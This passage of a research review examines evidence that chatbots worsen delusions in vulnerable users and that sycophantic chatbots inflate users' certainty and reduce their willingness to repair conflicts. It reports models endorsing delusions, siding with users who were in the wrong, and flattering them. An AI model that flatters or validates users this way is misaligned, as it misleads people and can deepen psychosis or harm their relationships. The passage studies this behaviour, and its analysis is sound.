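The odds ratios are unadjusted, so loneliness, other mental illness or other factors could account for part of them. Overlap between questionnaires, of the kind described in the section on schizotypy, may also inflate the last two, as Buck and Maheux acknowledge.

The survey also didn't ask how the chatbots replied. A person who reads about a secret message and asks ChatGPT what it means may get an elaborate interpretation or a suggestion to talk to someone. Either way, the person could agree that AI helped them make sense of the message. The survey therefore shows that people at risk more often bring such beliefs to chatbots, but it doesn't show whether the chatbots strengthen those beliefs.

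### Psychiatric records and reports of harm

A Danish team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions, searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness for mentions of chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* reports several cases of apparent harm, mostly worsened delusions. The notes of 38 patients up to June 2025 were compatible with harm, and delusions were the main problem for 11 of them. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently helpful ways, such as to relieve loneliness.

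Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at an American medical centre. Among 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, they found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened a psychosis, or about one in 7,700. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 15 cases. The notes didn't usually identify the model, but 24 of the interactions appeared in notes written after GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

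Both studies probably missed many cases, because clinicians didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots. They also relied on a clinician's or patient's impression that the chatbot had made things worse. Nobody could know how the same patients would have fared without one.

In the American study, 61% of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of 17 patients with psychotic disorders whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use, such as looking for recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. The difference could also reflect how the notes were written. Patients who have been ill for years have longer records, which are more likely to mention harmless use, and clinicians may look harder for a cause when someone first becomes psychotic.

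The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors in the psychosis, not the main cause. They thought it had also affected the patient's engagement with treatment. A chatbot could therefore do harm by turning a patient against treatment, even if it did not create or strengthen the original delusion.

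The largest collection of personal accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports, about half of them from relatives, partners or friends. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 68% of the reports. Clinicians judged that delusions were present in 102 reports, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Grandiose delusions were 1.7 times as common as persecutory ones, which would fit with chatbots flattering their users. Four reports described a suicide.

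Everyone who filled in the form already blamed a chatbot, so these reports can show what such episodes look like but not how common they are. The chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed came partly from members of the same group, and *DelusionEval* reuses logs from that research. The three studies draw on much the same community, so they aren't independent evidence.

### What OpenAI's figures mean

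In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania (quoted in Bergson and colleagues). ChatGPT has since reached 900 million weekly users, according to Morrin and colleagues, and 0.07% of them would be 630,000 people.

That number doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. ChatGPT has so many users that a great many of them must have psychotic or bipolar disorders, and they would show signs of illness wherever they wrote. To detect harm, OpenAI would have to compare its figure with the expected rate among similar people who don't use chatbots, or track whether signs of psychosis increase after people start using ChatGPT heavily.

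The 0.013% prevalence that Bergson and colleagues report measures something different from OpenAI's figure, although they say the two converge. Their figure is the share of mental health patients whose notes over more than three years described a psychosis that a chatbot had apparently worsened, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who show possible signs of an emergency in one week, whatever the cause.

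### Three explanations

Chatbots may worsen symptoms, symptoms may lead people to use chatbots more, or something else may cause both the symptoms and the heavier use. These explanations are compatible, and a feedback loop between symptoms and chatbot use requires the first two to be true at once.

The timing of reported harms is some evidence that chatbots worsen symptoms, though it has other possible explanations. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained a memory across conversations in the same month. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, most of the dated harms began between April and September 2025. The number of users was also growing, however, and the support group began collecting these reports in August 2025, when people would naturally have described recent events. A better test would compare people who received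 a more sycophantic model at different dates for reasons unrelated to their health.

Symptoms could also lead people to use chatbots more. The scoping review notes that people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often consult search engines about their delusional perceptions, and people now use chatbots for much of what they once used search engines for. Heavy chatbot use might then be an early sign of illness, which would explain the survey results even if the chatbots' replies did no harm.

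The most obvious candidates for a third factor are loneliness, lack of sleep and drug use. To see how much loneliness might explain, suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of young adults are lonely, and that half of them score above the cutoff for psychosis risk, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose also that 25% of lonely people use AI several times a day, compared with 8% of the others, and that risk and use are otherwise unrelated. Heavy use would then be more common among people at elevated risk (17% against 12%), an odds ratio of about 1.5. Buck and Maheux found 2.56. One strong common cause therefore probably wouldn't explain the whole association, but several together could.

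Chatbots have probably made delusions worse in some people who were already becoming ill. The conversations and the clinical accounts both fit this, and several widely used models repeatedly endorsed delusions in tests. The evidence is too weak to estimate how often this happens or to show that chatbots have raised the number of people who become psychotic.

### People with no earlier vulnerability

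Of the 28 American patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, but 24 had previously had outpatient treatment and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. The researchers thought the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and had amplified existing symptoms in 18 others.

The support group's reports may understate how many people had a psychiatric history. Only 32% mention an earlier diagnosis, but the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about one. Among people who reported their own experiences, 55% had an earlier diagnosis. Raters suspected a new mental illness in 45% of the reports, but they often disagreed about which illnesses were new.

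Many people in these reports still had no known diagnosis, and some of them may have had no unusual vulnerability. The median age was 35, whereas the early symptoms of schizophrenia typically appear between the late teens and mid-twenties. Some of these episodes may therefore differ from the usual onset of schizophrenia, though people who join a support group and fill in a form may simply be older than others who become ill.

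However, people can be vulnerable without a diagnosis. They may be high in schizotypy, have a parent with schizophrenia or have started sleeping three hours a night, and their medical records may show none of this. Dohnány and colleagues think that the loop could affect anyone to some degree, but say it is unknown whether people outside the at-risk groups drift towards false beliefs in subtler ways. No published study appears to have measured psychosis risk before people began using chatbots heavily and then followed them, so "no earlier vulnerability" may often mean only that nobody had looked for it.

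## Flattering chatbots: who is affected most

Flattering chatbots can make people more certain that they were right in a conflict and less willing to apologise. Researchers know much less about who is most affected. They have tested whether these effects vary with personality, attitudes to AI and similar characteristics, but apparently not with rationality, need for cognition, intellectual humility, bullshit receptivity or schizotypy. A trait could also make people enjoy or seek out flattery without making them more susceptible to its effects.

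### Why agreement escapes scrutiny

People have a reason to look for flaws in a chatbot's argument when it contradicts their opinion, but not when it agrees with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether films are getting longer. The chatbot will probably agree, but it would probably also agree with a user who asked whether films are getting shorter. Each user sees only one of these answers, so neither has any sign that something is wrong.

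Good reasoning doesn't solve this problem. The same article argues that a rational person who sees only evidence chosen to fit a belief will become more confident in that belief. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a similar model, in which even a perfectly rational user becomes more confident in a hunch as a chatbot approves bolder and bolder versions of it.

A chatbot's approval is weak evidence that someone is right if it would approve nearly as often when they were wrong. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that she was right to leave her brother out of a party. Agreement from a friend who would take her side in 90% of cases where she was right and 30% of cases where she was wrong should raise her confidence to 82%. Agreement from a chatbot that would take her side in 90% and 80% of those cases should raise it only to 63%.

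If she treats the chatbot like the frank friend, she will end up at 82% on almost no evidence. Her logic would be fine, but she would be wrong about the chatbot. Protection against flattery may therefore depend less on a habit of reflection than on knowing how readily chatbots agree. Someone who dislikes thinking but has seen a chatbot praise their every idea may be safer than a reflective person using one for the first time.

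### Conflicts with friends and family

The most detailed evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which first compared 11 language models with human advisers. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

The article reports that the models endorsed users' actions 48% more often than people did on general requests for advice. The 48% is a difference in percentage points, so this wording understates the gap. Tables in a preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) show that human advisers endorsed the user in 39% of replies that took a clear side, while the models averaged about 87%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

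The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit. In one conflict, a man reveals his wife's pregnancy to his family at his brother's home, three weeks after the brother's wife miscarried. Participants read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

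In the third experiment, people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to stay polite and empathetic either way. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on seven-point scales, when the model agreed with them than when it disagreed.

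| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects also appeared in people's messages to the other person, where 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. Neither a friendlier tone nor the label changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

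The live chat probably had smaller effects because people discussed their own conflicts, which they remembered and probably already had an opinion about. An outside verdict has more influence on someone imagining a quarrel, who has only a paragraph to go on. The live-chat figures are therefore the better guide to ordinary use.

Neither design can show how much of the effect came from flattery, because the comparison chatbot told people they were wrong. Part of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler. A trait that changed the gap might therefore affect how people take criticism and have nothing to do with flattery. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral comparison but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

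### Flattery or missing criticism

Experiments on politics have come closer to separating the two. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, covering gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. Some participants talked to a chatbot that affirmed their political views, others talked to one that questioned them, and a comparison group discussed cats and dogs.

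The affirming chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning one did the reverse. Users of the affirming chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They thought their chatbot was unbiased, whereas users of the questioning chatbot thought theirs was highly biased.

The third experiment compared sycophantic chatbots that supplied facts favouring the user's side with ones that offered only validation. The one-sided facts were the main reason people's attitudes became more extreme and certain, while validation was the main source of their enjoyment. So someone who is unaffected by compliments could still become more extreme after reading true facts that all support their side.

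*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot as the comparison, with a second model removing any affirming language from its replies. The largest of the paper's five studies randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups. Three groups each discussed personal dilemmas with one chatbot, either sycophantic, neutral or challenging, in 12 sessions over three weeks. The fourth had no sessions.

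People in the sycophantic group were more certain of their views than those in the challenging group, but not detectably more than those in the neutral group. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, compared with a neutral one, did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more or make them less willing to see that person's side. Much of the effect on how people judge their own conflicts may therefore come from the chatbot not criticising them. Personal advice also gives a chatbot fewer facts to select from than politics does, which might explain why affirmation alone had less effect here.

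Flattery lowered people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. After three weeks, the group with the sycophantic chatbot rated this satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

An ordinary chatbot's sycophancy may do less harm than these results suggest. In Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 people each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one, or decided without a chat. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. If flattery pushes people further towards what they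 already favour, people with opposite leanings should have ended up further apart.

They ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the opposite. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not push them significantly further apart than no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned useful facts from the chatbot and allowed for its tendency to agree, as the woman in the example should have done.

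They also point out that standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes in the political experiments. A smaller experiment is consistent with this. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four, but those whose version was told to put accuracy above agreement were more likely to lose confidence. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences in how often opinions changed.

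### Which traits changed the effect

Cheng and colleagues tested about 20 characteristics as moderators. They measured attitudes to AI with a four-item questionnaire that is close to a measure of trust in AI. They recorded age, gender, race, and knowledge and use of AI. They measured the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) with ten questions. They did not measure intelligence, cognitive reflection, actively open-minded thinking, need for cognition, intellectual humility, bullshit receptivity, schizotypy or psychosis risk.

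In the first experiment, agreement had a larger effect on people with positive attitudes to AI. Each extra point on the attitude questionnaire increased the effect of agreement on how right they felt by about 0.3 points. In the second, agreement had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, both on how right they felt (an interaction of 0.72) and on their willingness to repair the conflict (−0.52). In the live chat, no moderator was significant after correction for multiple tests.

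The evidence on attitudes to AI is a little stronger than this suggests. According to the preprint's tables, each extra point on the measure of attitudes to AI made the fall in willingness to repair 0.21 points larger in the first experiment and 0.20 points larger in the live chat. Neither result alone is significant after correcting for about 20 tests, but the two estimates are almost identical, and combining them gives a p-value of about 0.0002.

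As in two of the studies of need for cognition, participants answered the questions about themselves too late, rating their attitudes to AI and the adviser's objectivity after they had read its verdict. If accepting the verdict makes people think better of AI, those who feel they were in the right will tend to like AI more if it told them they were right, and less if it told them they were wrong. Positive attitudes would then appear in the regression to amplify the effect of sycophancy, even if they had no influence on anyone's reaction.

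Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring trust in AI advice before the conversations. That trust did not moderate any of the main outcomes, nor did agreeableness or the strength of people's social ties. But the effects were so small that a moderator would have been hard to detect. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, like the one on social satisfaction, the trial had only about a one in four chance of detecting a trait that made the effect 50% larger in people one standard deviation above average on that trait.

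| Study | Characteristics tested | Those that changed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined conflicts | Attitudes to AI, Big Five, age, gender, race, AI knowledge and use; perceived objectivity in the second experiment | Attitudes to AI in the first experiment, perceived objectivity in the second |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | The same, without perceived objectivity | None after correction |
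| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Trust in AI advice, agreeableness, strength of social ties | None |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | How often people use AI | Weekly users moved further from their initial leaning |

The result for frequent users fits the idea that experience teaches people to discount chatbots' approval. The first imagined-conflict experiment also gave weak evidence for this. People who had used more AI models lost less of their willingness to repair the conflict after a flattering reply, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction. Frequent users may also differ from others in age, education or work, so it isn't clear that experience protects them.

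Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic AI. The average effect held after they controlled for personality and demographics, so it isn't confined to a group they could identify. People may still differ in how susceptible they are. With 800 people and about 20 tests, a trait's influence would count as significant only if it changed the live-chat effect by at least about 0.35 points per standard deviation, a third of the whole effect. An average rise of one point could also come from a third of people rising by three points and the rest not changing.

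Researchers could test one of the missing traits, intellectual humility, without running a new experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues measured it before and after the three weeks to see whether flattery would lower it. It did not (the difference from the neutral group was 0.01 standard deviations). The data are public, and the scores from before the trial could show whether intellectually humble people responded differently to the sycophantic chatbot.

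Humility might protect people better against flattery than against argument, because someone who suspects they were partly to blame for a quarrel has reason to doubt a chatbot that says otherwise. The effect of need for cognition is harder to predict. People who enjoy thinking may notice that the chatbot has left out the other person's side, or they may enjoy building on its arguments.

### Liking flattery

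People may dislike obvious flattery and still like a chatbot that agrees with them. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed an eight-item questionnaire at Michael Inzlicht's laboratory at the University of Toronto. In three studies, 877 people read someone else's conversation with a chatbot and rated how the chatbot had behaved. Their answers fell into three groups:

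| Part of sycophancy | Sample statement about the chatbot | How people saw chatbots that scored high |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | Mixed |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | Unfavourably |
| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | Favourably |

People also tended to see sycophantic chatbots as empathetic. Participants in these studies answered questions about the chatbot's personality, not their own, so the studies can't show who likes flattery most. People may notice flattery more easily when it is aimed at someone else.

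According to Naveed and Fain, another study that Inzlicht co-wrote found that sycophantic help could keep people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. The participants the study describes as misled were novices. People who know the subject have fewer misconceptions for a chatbot to endorse, so knowledge may matter more than personality in this kind of task.

Whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots depends on the alternative. In the live chat about real conflicts, people rated the agreeing chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality than the disagreeing one's and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. But Naveed and Fain found that people liked the sycophantic versions of their model no better than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy made people enjoy the chatbot less and consider it less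 useful. People seem to like agreement up to a point, which ordinary chatbots may already have reached.

People who like a chatbot more are not necessarily more affected by it. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues trusted a reply more and rated it more highly when told it came from a human rather than an AI, but it did not influence them more. In reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues, compliments were associated with successful persuasion, but they were not randomly assigned, so they may not have caused it. A questionnaire about how much people enjoy praise would therefore be a doubtful way to identify those whom flattery will mislead.

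### Seeking flattery

In the last study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people each had a short conversation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

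Narcissistic people seem likely to seek out flattery because they feel superior to others and crave admiration. The Next Web's *Narcissism, Machiavellianism, and the people who lean hardest on AI* describes Kağan Kırcaburun's survey of 677 adult AI users. The survey measured problematic use, meaning compulsive use that starts to interfere with everyday life. Narcissism predicted such use more consistently than Machiavellianism, psychopathy or sadism did.

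The survey doesn't show that flattery is the attraction, because it measured use, not how the chatbots replied or which replies people wanted. A concern with status explained part of the link between narcissism and problematic use, which is consistent with a wish for admiration. Among men, a dislike of uncertainty also explained part of the link, and people with that dislike may want a quick answer more than a compliment. Few participants had serious problems with their use. Kırcaburun also measured everything at one time, so heavy use could have come before these traits.

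In a direct test, researchers could first measure participants' narcissism, then let them choose among the three chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues used. Half would get the chatbot they chose, and the rest would get one at random. The choices would show whether narcissistic people seek flattery, and the randomly assigned group would show whether flattery changes them more than it changes other people. Narcissistic people might well be the most likely to seek flattery but the least changed by it, since they already think highly of themselves.

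### Loneliness and dependence

Researchers have also linked loneliness to heavy chatbot use. The Next Web describes a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with nearly a thousand people. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. The differences were small, and largest among people who were lonely or inclined to rely on the chatbot at the start.

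This is weaker evidence about flattery than it may seem. Participants largely chose how much to use the chatbot, so those having a bad month may have used it more. Lonely people also tend to stay lonely whether or not they use a chatbot. The researchers did not compare a flattering chatbot with a candid one, so the results could reflect the time people spent chatting rather than anything the chatbot wrote.

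The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues did make that comparison, and flattery had no greater effect on people with weaker social ties. Loneliness may therefore predict who comes to depend on a chatbot without predicting who is most affected by its flattery. But weak social ties are not the same as loneliness, since people with many friends can feel lonely, and three weeks may be too short for dependence to develop. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day because they have nobody else will also hear far more flattery than a trial participant did in 12 sessions, so the total effect may be larger even if each compliment affects them both equally.

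## How well traits can predict who will be harmed

None of the traits described so far strongly predicts whom a chatbot will mislead. Combining several of them into one score helps less than it might seem, because the traits overlap. Even a fairly good score would miss most of the people who come to harm, and almost everyone it flagged would be unharmed.

### How much the traits overlap

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* reports two studies in which people completed 15 measures of personality and thinking style and then judged whether 80 claims were true. The 274 Americans in the first study judged political headlines, and the 222 people in the second, most of them British, judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines. The table shows how five of the measures correlated with people's judgements. One of these, conspiracy mentality, is a general belief that secret groups control events.

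| Trait | Believing false claims: politics | Believing false claims: vaccines | Discernment: politics | Discernment: vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | −0.19 | −0.27 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.31 | −0.36 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Bullshit receptivity | 0.29 | 0.24 | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| Conspiracy mentality | 0.31 | 0.39 | −0.14 | −0.48 |
| Intellectual humility | −0.17 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

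Intellectual humility predicted belief in false claims only in the first study. The other four traits predicted both belief and discernment in both studies, largely because of what they have in common. When the researchers separated this shared part, which they call reflective open-mindedness, from what is unique to each trait, it predicted discernment in both studies. Cognitive reflection, actively open-minded thinking and conspiracy mentality only sometimes added to the prediction.

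Overlap limits what a combined score can do. If k traits each correlate at r with an outcome and at ρ with one another, the best combination of them correlates with the outcome at:

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Four traits that each correlate at 0.3 with an outcome would have a combined correlation of 0.6 with it if they were unrelated to one another. If they correlate with one another at 0.33, about as strongly as cognitive reflection and bullshit receptivity do, the combined correlation would be only 0.43. Adding more such traits could not raise it above 0.52.

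Need for cognition may add little to what an intelligence test predicts. According to *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents*, some studies find that its link with susceptibility to misinformation is weak or inconsistent once they account for cognitive ability. In the reasoning experiments of Jones and colleagues, the total score on a ten-part susceptibility questionnaire predicted who would switch answers no better than its need for cognition subscale alone (3.9 percentage points per standard deviation in both cases).

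It may be simpler to test directly whether people can tell true information from false. In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, people judge whether news headlines are real. Their scores correlate at 0.49 with actively open-minded thinking, 0.29 with cognitive reflection and −0.21 with bullshit receptivity, so a short headline test reflects some of what these traits measure. But an AI can answer a reader's objections and a headline can't, so people who score well may be no harder to persuade in a conversation.

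No study appears to have measured all the traits from earlier sections in the same people and then exposed them to a persuasive AI. We therefore do not know, for example, how much measuring schizotypy would improve a prediction based on reflective open-mindedness.

### Trust in AI and its scales

Trust in AI, a person's general expectation that AI output is dependable, overlaps little with need for cognition or intelligence, and was a much stronger predictor than either in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments. This makes it the most promising addition to a combined score, provided that the questionnaires measure it properly.

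The most common trust questionnaire has 12 statements. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 for automated systems in general. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested it on three AI applications and found that people answered its statements very consistently (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.9). It also offers a short form for studies with little time.

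A scale can get consistent answers and still measure more than one thing. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and fill in the same questionnaire. A model with two factors, trust and distrust, fit their answers better than a model with one. Someone who has never used a chatbot may feel little trust or distrust, while a programmer who uses one daily may rely on it for some tasks and be deeply suspicious of it for others. A single score could fail to distinguish these two people.

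*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) divides trust differently, into competent trust (roughly, thinking that the AI knows what it is doing) and emotional trust (feeling comfortable relying on it). Competent trust predicted more persuasion and emotional trust predicted less, with standardised coefficients of 0.196 and −0.200, so a questionnaire that mixed the two would barely predict persuasion. If the two correlated at 0.7, for example, even competent trust on its own would correlate with persuasion at only about 0.196 − 0.7 × 0.200 = 0.06.

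That could help explain why trust predicted larger effects in some of the trials described in earlier sections but not in others.

The standard questionnaire was also designed for rating a particular system. Shaw and Nave gave participants three statements from it after they had worked on seven problems with a chatbot, so some may have been rating that chatbot rather than AI in general.

### Confidence, knowledge and experience of AI

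People's confidence in their answer before the conversation is a simpler predictor. In the reasoning experiments, the AI talked people out of a correct answer about 82% of the time when they were 50% confident in it and 60% of the time when they were 90% confident. That 22-point difference is nearly three times the gap between people one standard deviation above and below average in need for cognition. Among people who started with a wrong answer, those who were confident were only slightly harder to persuade than those who were unsure (77% against 83%).

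Confidence is specific to a question, though. Someone may be certain about vaccines but unsure about pensions, so researchers would have to measure confidence separately for each topic. Confidence therefore helps predict which conversations will change minds, but it is much less useful for finding people who are vulnerable in general. Knowledge also varies by topic, and people's ratings of their own expertise didn't predict resistance at all in these experiments.

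Experience of AI would be a more convenient predictor because it applies to every topic. The most detailed evidence comes from *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), in which 813 people in China discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model. Average attitudes rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. People with more experience of AI changed less, as did those with more trust in science.

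The researchers suggest that experienced users have seen AI make mistakes and judge it more critically, but the results also have a more mundane explanation. The table shows the estimated difference one extra point on each seven-point scale made in the full sample.

| Characteristic | Attitude before the conversation | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of AI | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| Trust in science | +0.30 | −0.21 |
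| Knowledge of AI | −0.22 | +0.05 (could be chance) |

Traits associated with a better initial opinion of the food were associated with a smaller gain, and traits associated with a worse one with a larger gain. The same pattern appeared when the researchers split the sample by whether people saw the food as risky. People who start high have less room to rise, and Xi and colleagues propose such a ceiling effect for trust in science. Unusually high ratings also tend to fall when people answer the same question again. Everyone in the study talked to the chatbot, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the pattern would have appeared without it.

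Resisting the chatbot was no sign of good judgement here, since 88% of its factual claims were traceable to credible sources.

Other findings on experience with AI are mixed, so it isn't yet a dependable way to identify who is safe. Research by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington, reported in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, suggests that people who know more about how AI models work are less susceptible. *Personalized to Persuade* found that AI literacy was associated with lower competent trust but didn't predict persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), neither experience nor expertise reliably predicted whether an AI succeeded in any of three scenarios (a donation, a payment and a hotel). Velez and colleagues saw larger effects among the heaviest users of their chatbot, although most of their subgroup differences could be due to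 chance.

### Why a real difference can be useless for individuals

Suppose people with a low need for cognition adopt a bad adviser's answer 72% of the time, and people with a high need for cognition do so 64% of the time. A large enough study would almost certainly detect this difference. But whatever a person's score, the best guess would still be that they will adopt the answer.

Harm is even harder to predict when it is rare. In an example with invented numbers, users' underlying liability to harm from chatbots follows a normal curve, and the 1% with the highest liability come to harm. A questionnaire correlates at 0.2 with liability, and a company flags the 10% of users with the highest scores.

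1. The top 1% of a normal curve begins 2.326 standard deviations above the average, so people come to harm when their liability exceeds 2.326.
2. The flagged users average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on the questionnaire. Their average liability is therefore 0.2 × 1.755 = 0.351.
3. Their liability varies almost as much as everyone else's. Selecting the top 10% removes 83% of the variance in scores, but scores account for only 4% of the variance in liability. The standard deviation in the flagged group is √(1 − 0.04 × 0.83) = 0.983.
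4. The threshold for harm is (2.326 − 0.351) / 0.983 = 2.01 standard deviations above the flagged group's average. About 2.2% of a normal curve lies beyond that point.

So about 2.2% of flagged users come to harm. The same steps with a correlation of 0.4 give an average liability of 0.702, a standard deviation of 0.931 and a harm rate of about 4.1%. For every 100,000 users, the results are:

| | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 |
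|---|---|---|
| Users who come to harm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users the company flags | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged and come to harm | 220 | 410 |
| Flagged but unharmed | 9,780 | 9,590 |
| Come to harm without a flag | 780 | 590 |
| **Share of harmed users with a flag** | **22%** | **41%** |
| **Share of flagged users who come to harm** | **2.2%** | **4.1%** |

Users flagged by the weaker questionnaire are about two and a half times as likely to come to harm as everyone else. That would be an important finding about the causes of harm. But if the questionnaire were used to choose individuals, about 98 of every 100 people it selected would not come to harm, and it would miss nearly four in five of those who needed help.

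The real figures could easily be worse. A correlation of 0.4 is about as high as the one between delusion-proneness and conspiracy belief, which is partly circular, and nobody has measured how closely any trait correlates with harm from chatbots. Some harms are also much rarer than 1%. An American medical centre found apparent chatbot-related worsening of psychosis in one in 7,700 of its mental health patients. At that rate, only about one in 2,500 people flagged by a questionnaire with a correlation of 0.2 would come to harm. The centre probably undercounted, but even if the true rate were ten times higher, there would be hundreds of false alarms for each correct one.

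### Why trait findings are often unreliable

The calculation assumes that researchers know the correlation. Four common faults in study design make published figures hard to rely on.

One problem is that testing many traits makes false positives likely. If a study tests 20 independent traits that have no effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 0.05 threshold is 64%. In the study of genetically modified food, the main table contains 21 tests of what changed the chatbot's effect, seven in each of three overlapping models. One headline finding is that knowledge of AI made people who saw the food as risky easier to persuade. Its p-value is 0.042, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 21 tests.

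Splitting a sample can also make groups look different when the evidence for a difference is weak. Experience of AI significantly reduced persuasion among people who saw the food as risky (estimate −0.217, p = 0.007) but not among the others (−0.113, p = 0.28). A direct comparison of the two estimates gives a p-value of about 0.43, so the effect may well be the same in both groups.

Measuring a trait after the conversation is a more serious fault, because the conversation may have changed it. Suppose 100 people all score 4 on trust in AI, and a chatbot changes the minds of 40 of them. Those 40 now trust AI more and score 5. If trust is measured only after the conversation, everyone who scores 5 will have changed their mind and nobody who scores 4 will have. Trust would appear to be a perfect predictor, although it had no influence on who changed their mind. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, in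 *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their estimates in this way without realising it.

This applies to trust in AI, which had the largest trait effect in the chatbot experiments, because Shaw and Nave measured trust at the end.

Asking about traits beforehand can also bias the results, because someone who has just answered a dozen questions about whether AI is deceptive may be more guarded in the conversation. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2025) analyses the trade-off between this priming and the bias that can come from asking afterwards, and considers a third design in which researchers randomly assign people to answer before or after. Measuring traits weeks earlier also makes priming less likely, but it costs more and some people drop out.

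Short scales add random error, which weakens correlations. An observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the scale's reliability. If a trait's true correlation with an outcome is 0.4 and the scale has a reliability of 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of 0.28 on average.

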